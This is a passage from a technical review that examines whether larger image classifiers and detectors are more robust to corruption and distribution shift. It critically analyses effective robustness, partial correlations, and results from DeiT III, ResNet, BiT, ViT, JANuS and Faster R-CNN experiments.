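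Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the noise result. In a simplified model, two classes form clouds of points, and a shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by $\alpha$ and the spread within each class by $\gamma$. Linear classifiers then fall close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and ordinary Gaussian noise changes this pattern because it is equally strong in all directions. When they gave the noise the same pattern as the images, clean accuracy explained 93% of the variation in accuracy under noise, up from 44%.

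The accuracy drop can also shrink as models improve even when they all lie on the same line. On an invented line with $a=-0.4$ and $b=1$, a model with 80% clean accuracy gets about 67% on shifted images, a loss of 13 points, while a model with 90% gets about 81%, a loss of 9. The smaller drop of the larger DeiT III models therefore doesn't by itself show that size helps beyond raising clean accuracy. In *DeiT III* (2022), the versions with extra pre-training data show a similar pattern on ImageNetV2, where the drop is 9.3 points for Small and 8.0 for Huge.

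In some settings, models with higher clean accuracy have lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that this can happen when models memorise noisy training data, and that scaling can strengthen the effect.

### Effective robustness

A model's effective robustness is its distance above the line. Taori and colleagues define it as

$$\rho=A_{\mathrm{shifted}}-\beta(A_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

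where $\beta(A_{\mathrm{clean}})$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with that clean accuracy. If the line predicts 70% and the model scores 73%, its effective robustness is 3 points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large or accurate it is.

On ImageNetV2, several of the ResNeXts trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above the line. Extra data did not always help, though. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

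High effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model useful. Taori and colleagues also tested models on neighbouring video frames that people could barely tell apart. Models trained to withstand deliberate attacks scored an average of 6.7 points above what their clean accuracy predicted. But the ResNet-50 versions had lost so much clean accuracy that they still scored 8.5 points lower on the difficult frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Researchers still use effective robustness to compare models of similar clean accuracy, as *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) does for vision transformers.

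### The partial correlation

Dünkel and colleagues used a related statistic, the partial correlation. It measures whether larger models have higher shifted accuracy than their clean accuracy would predict. Let $N$ be model size, $S$ shifted accuracy and $C$ clean accuracy, and let $r$ be the ordinary correlation between two of them. Then

$$r_{NS\cdot C}=\frac{r_{NS}-r_{NC}\,r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NC}^2)(1-r_{SC}^2)}}$$

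This is the same as fitting one straight line to predict size from clean accuracy and another to predict shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, then correlating the two sets of residuals.

Suppose that size has a correlation of 0.90 with shifted accuracy and 0.95 with clean accuracy, and that the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. These values are invented. They give

$$r_{NS\cdot C}=\frac{0.90-0.95\times0.98}{\sqrt{(1-0.95^2)(1-0.98^2)}}=\frac{-0.031}{0.062}\approx-0.50$$

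Larger models do much better on shifted images in this example, yet the partial correlation is clearly negative. It would be about +0.31 if the correlation between size and shifted accuracy were 0.95 instead of 0.90. The partial correlation is this sensitive because, when all three quantities rise nearly together, it depends on small differences between large correlations.

### How much the value of −0.358 can support

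For the DeiT III series, Dünkel and colleagues report a partial correlation of −0.358, which they call significantly negative. From this they conclude that higher clean accuracy, rather than the number of parameters, explains the improvement.

The table shows that larger DeiT III models did better on shifted images, but the negative value means that they did slightly less well than their clean accuracy would predict. Taken literally, this would mean that size slightly lowers accuracy on shifted images once clean accuracy is fixed, which goes further than the conclusion that size has no effect.

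Whether the partial correlation is significant depends on how many data points went into it, which Dünkel and colleagues do not state. If they used one average per model, there would be only five points, and a value at least this far from zero would turn up about 64% of the time if the true correlation were zero. Reaching the usual 5% threshold would take at least 32 independent points. Counting each of the 14 shifts separately gives 70 points, and counting each strength as well gives 350, but these points are not independent because they all come from the same five models. The p-values in the supplement are for the slope between clean and shifted accuracy across 16 models, not for this correlation.

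Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from small sets of models before. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) contradicted several earlier studies of image classifiers but reproduced most of their findings when it used similarly small sets of models.

The sign is uncertain too. Across the five models in the table, parameter count correlates at 0.91 with accuracy at strength 2.5 and at 0.82 with ImageNet accuracy, and the two accuracies correlate at 0.98. With these values, the formula gives +0.93, not a negative value. Using the logarithm of the parameter count, or averaging accuracy over all five strengths, also gives a positive result. Treating every shift as a separate data point would not change the sign, because each model appears equally often in every condition.

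This calculation doesn't prove that size has a benefit of its own. The published shifted accuracies are whole percentages, and after adjusting for clean accuracy, the remaining differences between models are less than half a point, so rounding alone could reverse the sign. The unrounded data may well give −0.358, but a result this sensitive to rounding is weak evidence either way.

The conclusion also depends on how clean accuracy is measured. Dünkel and colleagues appear to have used accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, which rises by 3.8 points from Small to Huge. On the unshifted generated images, all five models score 91 or 92%, so clean accuracy on those images cannot explain a four-point gain at strength 2.5. The images may be too easy to reveal differences between the models.

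Among the ResNets in the same benchmark, ImageNet accuracy rises from 71.5% for ResNet-18 to 81.7% for ResNet-152. Accuracy at strength 2.5 rises only from 72% to 73%, and ResNet-34 does best at 75%. DeiT III gained about four points on shifted images with a much smaller improvement on ImageNet. Higher ImageNet accuracy was evidently not enough to improve the ResNets much on these shifted images, so it is a less convincing explanation for DeiT III's gain.

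Parameter count is a rough measure of how models of different sizes differ. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) compared many transformer designs and found that the embedding dimension, the number of values that represent each patch, mattered most for accuracy on shifted images. Increasing only the embedding dimension of a ViT-B-32 gave better results than switching to the standard ViT-L-32, which is larger in several respects.

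### Clean accuracy as part of the effect of size

Even a precise partial correlation would measure something narrower than whether larger models resist corruption better. Taori and colleagues call clean accuracy a confounder, something that distorts a comparison and needs to be controlled for. Controlling for it makes sense when testing an augmentation method, because a more accurate network could make the method look better than it is. In a size series, however, the difference in size causes much of the difference in clean accuracy. A larger network may learn features that identify objects better in both clear weather and snow, and controlling for clean accuracy removes this benefit from the estimate.

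The invented correlations show how much this can matter. If every quantity is measured in standard deviations, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy splits into a direct part and a part that runs through clean accuracy:

$$\underbrace{0.90}_{\text{total}}\approx\underbrace{-0.32}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{0.95\times1.28}_{\text{through clean accuracy}}$$

The figures −0.32 and 1.28 are the coefficients on size and clean accuracy in a regression of shifted accuracy on both. The direct part is negative, as the partial correlation was, but the total is strongly positive. If size causes the higher clean accuracy, the total is the relevant figure for choosing a model for bad weather. The direct part is relevant to whether size protects against snow in a way that other improvements in clean accuracy would not.

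The direct part is also hard to observe, because no two DeiT III models have the same ImageNet accuracy. Estimating it means comparing Small with a hypothetical Huge model that is no more accurate on clean images. A developer could produce such a model by training Huge on less data or stopping early, but either change might also affect its robustness.

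## Classifier families in which the larger model gains little or nothing

The largest version of a classifier is not always the most robust, even when it is the most accurate on clean images. Wang and colleagues tested dozens of released networks with a single pipeline for the revised version of their survey. A few of the larger networks did no better on corrupted images than smaller versions of the same design. They concluded that large models gain too little robustness to justify the computation they require, but their results support this conclusion much more strongly for some families than for others.

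### Small reversals in ResNet, DenseNet and CoAtNet

The survey covers two newer test sets as well as ImageNet-C. ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ has ten corruptions, such as checkerboards and sparkles, chosen to look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-3DCC accounts for scene geometry, so its fog, for example, depends on distance. It also adds effects such as video compression. The last three columns give the mCE on each test set for networks trained only on ImageNet-1k.

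| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.6 | 81.9 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 82.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 55.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.0 | 76.9 | 71.4 | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.7 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 67.9 |
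| CoAtNet-nano | 15.1 | 77.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| CoAtNet-0 | 27.4 | 78.9 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 67.4 |
| CoAtNet-1 | 41.7 | 81.7 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

ResNet-152 did 0.3 to 1.1 points worse than ResNet-101 on all three test sets. The tests compare the same two trained networks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separately trained pairs would be. Another training run of ResNet-152 might have come out ahead.

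DenseNet-201 has 2.5 times as many parameters as DenseNet-121, but it did only slightly better on ImageNet-C and 1.4 points worse on ImageNet-3DCC. DenseNet-161, which has fewer layers than DenseNet-201 but more channels, did best. It beat DenseNet-121 by 2.9 points on ImageNet-C, compared with 7.0 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's original benchmark. The estimated benefit of size can therefore vary by several points between studies, even for the same two designs.

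In CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention, the result depends on the test set. Going from nano to the next size up, CoAtNet-0, raised the mCE by 0.7 points on ImageNet-C and 4.8 on ImageNet-3DCC but lowered it by 2.0 on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. CoAtNet-1 was clearly better than both on all three test sets.

In each of these reversals the larger network had higher clean accuracy, so ordinary overfitting does not explain them. The larger networks also changed their predictions less often on ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which a corruption or a small movement changes the picture from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues measured the rate of these prediction changes as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. It fell from 38.4% for ResNet-101 to 36.3% for ResNet-152, from 56.2% for DenseNet-121 to 49.2% for DenseNet-201, and from 46.3% for CoAtNet-nano to 39.5% for CoAtNet-0.

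Lightweight networks for phones and similar devices may be another exception. Some evidence suggests that neither a larger version nor extra training data makes EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 or MobileNetV3 more robust, but it covers robustness broadly, including to deliberate attacks. For corruption alone, the larger EfficientNet was more robust in the survey's results. EfficientNet-B4 has about twice as many parameters as EfficientNet-B2, and its mCE was lower by 8.0 points on ImageNet-C, 9.6 on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ and 5.6 on ImageNet-3DCC. B4's higher input resolution may account for part of this difference.

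### Gains above 100 million parameters

Wang and colleagues plotted size against mCE for 35 networks. As size increased, mCE fell roughly linearly up to about 100 million parameters, then improved very little. Within each family, the gain per doubling of parameters, calculated from their ImageNet-C results, is less uniform.

| Smaller and larger version | Pre-training | Parameters (millions) | mCE | Fall in mCE per doubling |
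|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-B → L | none | 119 → 212 | 46.5 → 46.0 | 0.6 |
| MViTv2-B → L | none | 51 → 218 | 44.5 → 41.9 | 1.2 |
| VOLO-D3 → D5 | none | 86 → 295 | 46.9 → 42.9 | 2.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 89 → 198 | 47.1 → 47.1 | 0.1 |
| Swin-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 88 → 197 | 44.7 → 41.7 | 2.6 |
| BEiTv2-B → L | ImageNet-21k | 87 → 304 | 37.5 → 28.6 | 4.9 |
| ViT-B/16 → L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 87 → 304 | 61.8 → 39.7 | 12.2 |

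Wang and colleagues tested the transformers MaxViT, MViTv2 and VOLO without pre-training on ImageNet-22k (also called ImageNet-21k), and the results fit the conclusion fairly well. BEiTv2 is an exception, since its larger version had an mCE almost nine points lower, while clean accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 87.4%. The 22-point gain for ViT is harder to interpret because the smaller model had unusually low clean accuracy, at 78.0% against 84.4% for the larger one, and a poorly trained small model can exaggerate the benefit of size.

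The larger ConvNeXt gained almost nothing on ImageNet-C, but it improved by 2.7 points on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ and 2.5 on ImageNet-3DCC. Liu and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points on ImageNet-C with 384-pixel input. The near-zero result therefore seems specific to particular trained networks on one test set, and is weak evidence that ConvNeXt stops improving at this size.

Going from MaxViT-B to MaxViT-L adds 92 million parameters and lowers mCE by half a point. Few developers would consider that gain worthwhile, but it doesn't mean that size has no effect.

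Larger networks can also give less reliable confidence scores. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet-C, VOLO-D3's calibration error was 1.7 times AlexNet's and VOLO-D5's was 2.3 times AlexNet's, although VOLO-D5 made fewer mistakes. In the MaxViT family, however, the largest version had the lowest calibration error.

### A small BiT that beat much larger ones

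The survey compares several BiT networks, which are ResNets designed for pre-training on large datasets. One BiT-50 was trained by distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", here a BiT-152. The other networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k in the usual way.

| Network | Training | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) | Loss (points) | mCE |
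|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-50 | distillation | 25.6 | 82.8 | 58.5 | 24.4 | 52.8 |
| BiT-50 | fine-tuning | 25.6 | 73.6 | 47.3 | 26.4 | 70.6 |
| BiT-101 | fine-tuning | 44.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 26.0 | 63.5 |
| BiT-152 | fine-tuning | 936.5 | 78.3 | 53.7 | 24.6 | 58.9 |

Larger models were still more robust within the fine-tuned series. The mCE fell by 11.7 points from BiT-50 to BiT-152, but BiT-152 has 37 times as many parameters, so the drop was about 2.2 points per doubling. Changing the training method lowered BiT-50's mCE by 17.8 points with no change in size.

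The distilled BiT-50 and the fine-tuned BiT-152 lost almost the same amount of accuracy to corruption, 24.4 and 24.6 points. The smaller network did better on corrupted images mainly because it started 4.5 points higher on clean ones. Distillation produced a better classifier, but there is little sign that it made BiT-50 more resistant to corruption than BiT-152.

The fine-tuned networks were also weak baselines. In the same survey, an ordinary ResNet-152 trained only on ImageNet-1k had an mCE of 57.0, slightly better than BiT-152's, even though it has about one-sixteenth as many parameters. Something other than size evidently limited the fine-tuned BiTs' robustness.

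The comparison shows that training can outweigh a very large difference in size. Large networks may still be useful for robustness, since the successful small network had a large one as its teacher. A developer may be able to use the large model during training and deploy only the small one. Testing the effect of size under distillation would require students of several sizes with the same teacher, and the survey has only one student.

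### A robustness score based on image frequencies

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, reports that parameter count does not correlate with robustness across ImageNet classifiers of different designs. The result comes from I-ASIDE, which estimates how much a classifier depends on coarse and fine detail and derives a robustness score from those estimates. The method first appeared in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024).

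The method divides an image's frequencies into eight bands, from broad shapes and shading to the finest detail. It then makes a filtered copy of the image for each of the 256 combinations of bands and runs every copy through the classifier. The value $v(S)$ of a combination $S$ is the average increase in the log-probability the classifier gives the correct label, compared with an image with every band removed.

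A band's contribution depends on which other bands are present. I-ASIDE therefore uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For band $i$ out of $M$ bands,

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, i}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the sum covers every combination without band $i$. With only two bands this is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose that low frequencies alone are worth 3, high frequencies alone 1 and both together 5. The low band adds 3 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The high band gets 1.5, and the two add up to 5.

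Luo rescales these values to sum to one, then takes a weighted sum. The weight is 1 for the lowest band and shrinks by a quarter at each step, to 0.13 for the highest. The final score compares this sum with that of a classifier that uses all bands equally. This score correlates with published mCE values and with classifiers' errors under white noise and Gaussian blur.

The lack of correlation between the score and model size is weaker evidence than a direct test on corrupted images would be. The score is based on the assumption that low frequencies are the robust ones, which suits noise and blur better than fog or reduced contrast. Luo chose the rate at which the weights shrink because it gave the best correlation with robustness. The score also does not rise steadily with reliance on low frequencies, because the formula uses the absolute difference from equal use. A classifier that relied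 only on the highest band would score 0.30, higher than the zero for one that used all bands equally, though trained classifiers are unlikely to be that extreme.

Luo's account of the result is inconsistent. Luo writes in the text that parameter count and robustness do not correlate, but answers "yes" in the chart's caption to the question of whether size plays a role. Luo also concludes in the text, more cautiously, that parameter count alone does not determine how far a model relies on robust features, which is compatible with a benefit of size within each design.

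### How pooling families can hide the effect of size

A comparison that pools different families of classifiers or detectors can show no correlation between model size and robustness, even if larger models are more robust within every family. This happens when the less robust families tend to have larger models. The six networks below are invented.

| Family | Parameters (millions) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
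| A | 10 | 54 |
| A | 20 | 51 |
| A | 40 | 48 |
| B | 40 | 58 |
| B | 80 | 55 |
| B | 160 | 52 |

Each doubling of the parameter count lowers the mCE by three points in both families. But across all six networks, the correlation between mCE and the logarithm of the parameter count is exactly zero. Family B's networks are four times as large on average, but their less robust design cancels out the benefit of their size. If every network in family B had an mCE two points higher, larger networks would appear less robust in the pooled data.

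Giving each family its own starting level solves this particular problem:

$$\mathrm{mCE}=a_f+b\,\log_2 N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $a_f$ is a constant for family $f$, and $b$ is the change in mCE per doubling. Fitting this equation to the table gives $b=-3$, while a single line through all six points has a slope of zero. The correction removes only differences between families, so $b$ still includes the effect of any training differences within a family.

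In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found a similar contrast when they measured how much an attacker had to alter an image to make each of 18 ImageNet classifiers fail. Across all 18, more accurate classifiers generally failed after smaller alterations. But within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks withstood slightly larger changes to individual pixels, even though the deeper ResNets and DenseNets were also more accurate. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture mattered more than size. Their results are not direct evidence about noise or fog, but they show that a trend across families can be the opposite of the trend within them.

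Some pairs in Wang and colleagues' survey could give the same impression for corruption. MViTv2-B, with 51 million parameters, had a slightly lower mCE on ImageNet-C than VOLO-D4 with 193 million or MaxViT-L with 212 million. However, pooling the families makes little difference to the overall trend among the eight MViTv2, VOLO and MaxViT networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. With a single line fitted to all eight, mCE falls by about 1.5 points per doubling of parameters, compared with about 1.7 when each family has its own intercept.

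## Classifiers trained on small datasets: when more parameters reduce robustness

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on at least 1.2 million images. Many applications have far fewer. PCam, a medical imaging dataset, has about 320,000. A larger network has more parameters to fit to the same images, so extra size might help less when data are scarce, or even do harm. Experiments that vary both model size and the amount of training data generally show that size helps more when data are plentiful. There is less evidence that size does harm when data are scarce, and overfitting is not the only possible explanation for such harm.

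### Three ResNets on 120,000 to 1.2 million images

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers using JANuS, a collection of training images they built for 100 of the ImageNet classes. The basic training set has about 120,000 images. Larger ones add images from OpenImages, a public photo dataset, and from collections gathered on the web.

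They trained ResNets with 26 and 50 layers, and a ResNet-50x4, which is a ResNet-50 scaled up fourfold with EfficientNet's rule, all from scratch for 256 epochs. The four tests measured natural distribution shift, using different pictures rather than copies of the originals with added noise, blur or compression. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, ImageNet-R has renditions such as paintings, and ImageNet-A has photographs that a ResNet-50 tends to get wrong. Average robustness is the mean accuracy on the four tests, and the last column divides it by clean accuracy.

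| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Average robustness (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | ResNet-26 | 81.0 | 73.6 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 40.3 | 49.8 |
| 120,000 | ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 37.8 | 15.3 | 42.4 | 48.7 |
| 120,000 | ResNet-50x4 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 48.6 |
| 240,000 | ResNet-26 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 20.4 | 47.6 | 55.5 |
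| 240,000 | ResNet-50 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| 240,000 | ResNet-50x4 | 90.3 | 83.8 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 22.9 | 50.1 | 55.5 |
| 1.2 million | ResNet-50 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 35.0 | 65.6 | 72.2 |
| 1.2 million | ResNet-50x4 | 90.9 | 86.6 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 38.7 | 65.8 | 72.4 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that more parameters improve average robustness, but only to a limited extent when data are scarce, and can reduce it with 120,000 images or fewer. Their scores give little support to the last claim. With 120,000 images, average robustness rises slightly with each increase in network size, and larger networks do worse only in the share of clean accuracy they keep. ResNet-26 does best on that measure partly because its clean accuracy is six points lower. Average robustness falls only at 240,000 images, where ResNet-50x4 scores 1.1 points below ResNet-50. Each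 combination has a single score and no range over repeated training runs, so chance could account for differences of about a point.

Larger changes in opposite directions also offset each other in the average. At all three dataset sizes, ResNet-50x4 does worse than ResNet-50 on sketches and renditions but better on ImageNet-A. Its deficit on sketches shrinks from 3.7 points with 120,000 training images to 1.8 points with 1.2 million.

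The extra parameters may not cause this pattern. EfficientNet's scaling rule normally raises input resolution too, and higher resolution alone had a similar effect in the same experiments. When Feuer and colleagues trained the ordinary ResNet-50 on 120,000 images at 384 pixels, it lost 3.6 points on sketches and 3.5 on renditions but gained 2.4 on ImageNet-A.

To check whether size helps more with more data, one can compare the gain from size at two data sizes. If $A$ is accuracy and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the smaller and larger training sets, the interaction is

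$$I=\bigl[A_{\text{large}}(d_2)-A_{\text{small}}(d_2)\bigr]-\bigl[A_{\text{large}}(d_1)-A_{\text{small}}(d_1)\bigr]$$

Going from ResNet-26 to ResNet-50 adds 2.1 points of average robustness with 120,000 training images and 3.6 points with 240,000, so the benefit of the larger model grows by 1.5 points with the extra data. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-50x4, the benefit grows by only 0.1 points between 120,000 and 1.2 million images. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

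Adding data had a much larger effect than adding parameters. ResNet-50's average robustness rose from 42.4% with 120,000 images to 65.6% with 1.2 million and 70.2% with 2.4 million. The larger sets also draw on more sources, so the number of images was not the only difference. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about as many images as the 1.2-million set, averaged 50.5% despite higher clean accuracy (95.6% against 90.8%). ImageNet-1k has ten times as many classes and takes its images from one source.

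### From sketches to noise and blur

Drawings lack much of the colour and texture of a photograph, while a corruption disturbs a photograph that is otherwise the same. A network could improve on one without improving on the other. The JANuS networks were also trained on randomly blurred images, so the blurs in ImageNet-C would not have been entirely new.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of robustness go together. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung et al., 2021) scored 39 models on ImageNet-C and other tests, including ImageNet-V2 and sets of video frames. The tests all ranked the models similarly. But the models varied widely in design and training data, and most of the tests added little information beyond clean accuracy.

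A large effect, such as the gain from ten times more data, would therefore probably also appear on corrupted images. A one-point difference between two ResNets might not, because clean accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy under Gaussian noise in Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

### The 100 most robust of 650 models

Feuer and colleagues also tested about 650 already trained models on the same four natural shifts and counted how many of the 100 most robust fell into each size group.

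| Parameters | Models tested | Among the 100 most robust | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 50 million | 438 | 13 | 3% |
| 50 to 100 million | 126 | 33 | 26% |
| over 100 million | 86 | 54 | 63% |

The last column is more informative than the raw count because most of the models tested were small. Models with over 100 million parameters made up 13% of the total but 54% of the top 100.

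Feuer and colleagues also averaged only the ten most robust models in each group, so that old, weak releases would not lower the averages. This favours the small models, since the best ten of 438 small models are a more selective group than the best ten of 86 large ones. The large models still had the higher average.

Neither comparison can show that size made the models robust because, as Feuer and colleagues note, a survey of released models cannot control for differences in design and training. Design can matter a great deal even among large networks. VOLO-D5 and VGG-16 both have more than 100 million parameters and were trained on the same 1.2 million images, but VOLO-D5 averaged 59.4% on the shifted tests and VGG-16 averaged 26.6%.

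The top 100 can also include several versions of one successful network, so the 54 large models are not 54 independent pieces of evidence. The ranking does not separate robustness from higher clean accuracy. The count is also little evidence about small datasets, because even a network trained on ImageNet-1k had ten times as many images as the basic JANuS set.

### ResNets with different amounts of pre-training

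Djolonga and colleagues tested the combination of model size and data more directly, and included ImageNet-C in their tests. They compared a ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, with a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide and has about 400 million. They pre-trained both networks on subsets of ImageNet-21k, from 1 million images to the full 13 million, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k. They also varied the length of pre-training from 112,000 to 1.12 million steps, and combined every length with every amount of data.

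The larger network often made substantially fewer errors, with relative reductions of 5 to 20% across the tests. The relative reduction is

$$r=1-\frac{E_{\text{large}}}{E_{\text{small}}}$$

where $E$ is the share of images that a network gets wrong. It generally grew with the amount of data and the length of training.

The relative reduction in error can grow with more data even when the larger network's absolute advantage stays the same. Suppose the smaller network has an error of 60% and the larger one 54% when trained on little data, and 40% and 34% when trained on more. The relative reduction rises from 10% to 15%, but the larger network avoids six errors per hundred images in both cases. Part of the apparent interaction between model size and dataset size could come from this arithmetic.

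A second result, which does not depend on the ratio, is that moving to the larger network could increase the error after long training on a subset of ImageNet-21k. ResNet-101x3 also did worse after 1.12 million steps than after 457,000, unless it had the full 13 million images. Djolonga and colleagues thought overfitting probably caused this. They described the pattern across their tests as a group, so its strength on ImageNet-C alone is less certain.

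Overfitting is plausible because images repeat more often in a small dataset. With the same batch size and number of steps, a network sees each image 13 times as often in a set of 1 million as in one of 13 million. By contrast, ResNet-101x3's error fell by 20 to 30% on most tests between the shortest training on 1 million images and the longest on 13 million. The longer run had ten times the steps and 13 times the images, so it repeated each image about as often as the shorter one.

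Repetition cannot fully explain the harm from long training. When Djolonga and colleagues ran the same experiment with images from JFT, a much larger Google dataset, the harm was much weaker. With only 1 or 5 million JFT images, 1.12 million steps often gave better accuracy than 457,000. The numbers of images and steps were similar in the two experiments, so some other property of the data, such as its variety or its labels, must have made a difference.

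They also tested how evenly the networks performed when an object changed position, size or angle, by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto plain backgrounds in more than 600,000 combinations. Additional pre-training data made accuracy more even, especially for the larger network, ResNet-101x3. The larger network again made better use of the extra data, although changes in position, size and angle are not corruptions.

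### Vision transformers with 1.3 to 300 million images

Vision transformers depend even more on large datasets. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. A transformer has to learn more of this from its training images. When trained on 120,000 JANuS images, the small vision transformer ViT-S-16 reached 71.3% clean accuracy and 25.6% average robustness, compared with 87.0% and 42.4% for ResNet-50, which has only slightly more parameters.

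*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compares transformers and ResNets of different sizes on ImageNet-C. The ViT models, Base, Large and Huge, have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and the ResNets have 23 to 965 million. Each network was pre-trained on one of three datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

| Pre-training set | Images | Effect of a larger ViT on accuracy under corruption | ViT compared with ResNets of similar size |
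|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | no improvement | less robust |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | improvement | stronger than with ImageNet-1k |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | steady improvement | more robust to most corruptions |

With pre-training on JFT-300M, error fell steadily on both clean and corrupted images as the networks grew, and it fell faster for transformers than for ResNets. With ImageNet-21k, the transformers did not have this advantage. For both designs, the gap in error between small and large networks widened as the pre-training set grew.

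As in DeiT III, patch size also varies. ViT-B/16 uses 16-pixel patches and ViT-L/32 uses 32-pixel patches, so the smaller network processes four times as many patches per image. Smaller patches improved robustness too, so only a comparison at the same patch size, such as ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/16, isolates the effect of a larger network.

More pre-training data likewise removed a reversal between the Swin Small and Swin Base backbones in Yamada and Otani's detectors.

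### Overfitting or too little training

If a larger network does no better than a smaller one on a small dataset, it may have overfitted or trained too briefly. Either would lower clean accuracy, so a low clean score alone is not enough to distinguish them. Accuracy on the training images and the effect of further training are better evidence of which occurred.

| Explanation | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on unseen clean images | Effect of longer training |
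|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | higher | lower | worse |
| Too few training steps | lower | lower | better |

Djolonga and colleagues' results with ImageNet-21k fit overfitting better. The large network got worse when trained longer on the subsets, whereas longer training would be expected to help if it had needed more steps. The harm also disappeared when the network was trained on the full set. However, their evidence concerns only overfitting to the pre-training images, because every network was fine-tuned on all of ImageNet-1k.

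The transformers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested are harder to judge. When trained only on ImageNet-1k, the larger versions did no better than the smaller ones on clean or corrupted images. Accuracy under corruption followed clean accuracy, so specialization to clean images isn't needed to explain the result. The cause could be overfitting or a training recipe that did not suit large transformers.

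Results from later transformers make the training recipe a plausible explanation. In both the DeiT III and Swin series, larger versions trained only on ImageNet-1k did better on shifted or corrupted images, so 1.3 million images can be enough for a larger transformer to be more robust. How much data a model of a given size needs depends on its design and training, including regularization.

Neither overfitting nor too little training explains the clearest losses in JANuS. With 240,000 images, ResNet-50x4 scored 3.1 points lower than ResNet-50 on sketches and 3.7 points lower on renditions, but only 0.1 points lower on clean images. The clean-image gap is about five images if the test set has ImageNet's usual 50 per class. Specialization to clean photographs and a difference in input resolution both fit these figures better.

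The JANuS experiments were also not well suited to detecting overfitting. Feuer and colleagues tested each network every 32 epochs and reported its best result, so the result for a network that overfitted late in training could come from an earlier, better version. Networks trained on more data also took more training steps. With 256 epochs and 256 images per step, a network took about 120,000 steps on the basic set and 1.2 million on the set ten times as large. A large network that did poorly on the basic set could therefore have had too few images, too few steps or both. Separating these causes would require training on the small set for longer and recording accuracy on the training images. The same check would help with detectors trained on small datasets.

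## Detectors with larger backbones, and the Swin Base that lost to Swin Small

A detector can be enlarged in its backbone or its head. On COCO-C, a larger backbone raised the score on corrupted images about as much as the score on clean ones, whereas a more elaborate head raised it only about half as much. The Swin Transformer was an exception, as networks with a Swin Base backbone lost a slightly larger share of their clean score than those with the smaller Swin Small. The researchers who found this attributed it to too little pre-training data, but they tested that explanation only for segmentation and left out one important comparison.

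### Faster R-CNN with four backbones

Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on COCO-C with four different backbones. Two of the backbones are ResNeXt-101 networks, one with 32 groups of four channels and the other with 64.

| Backbone | Clean mAP | mPC | Loss (points) | rPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, 32 groups | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5 |
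| ResNeXt-101, 64 groups | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6 |

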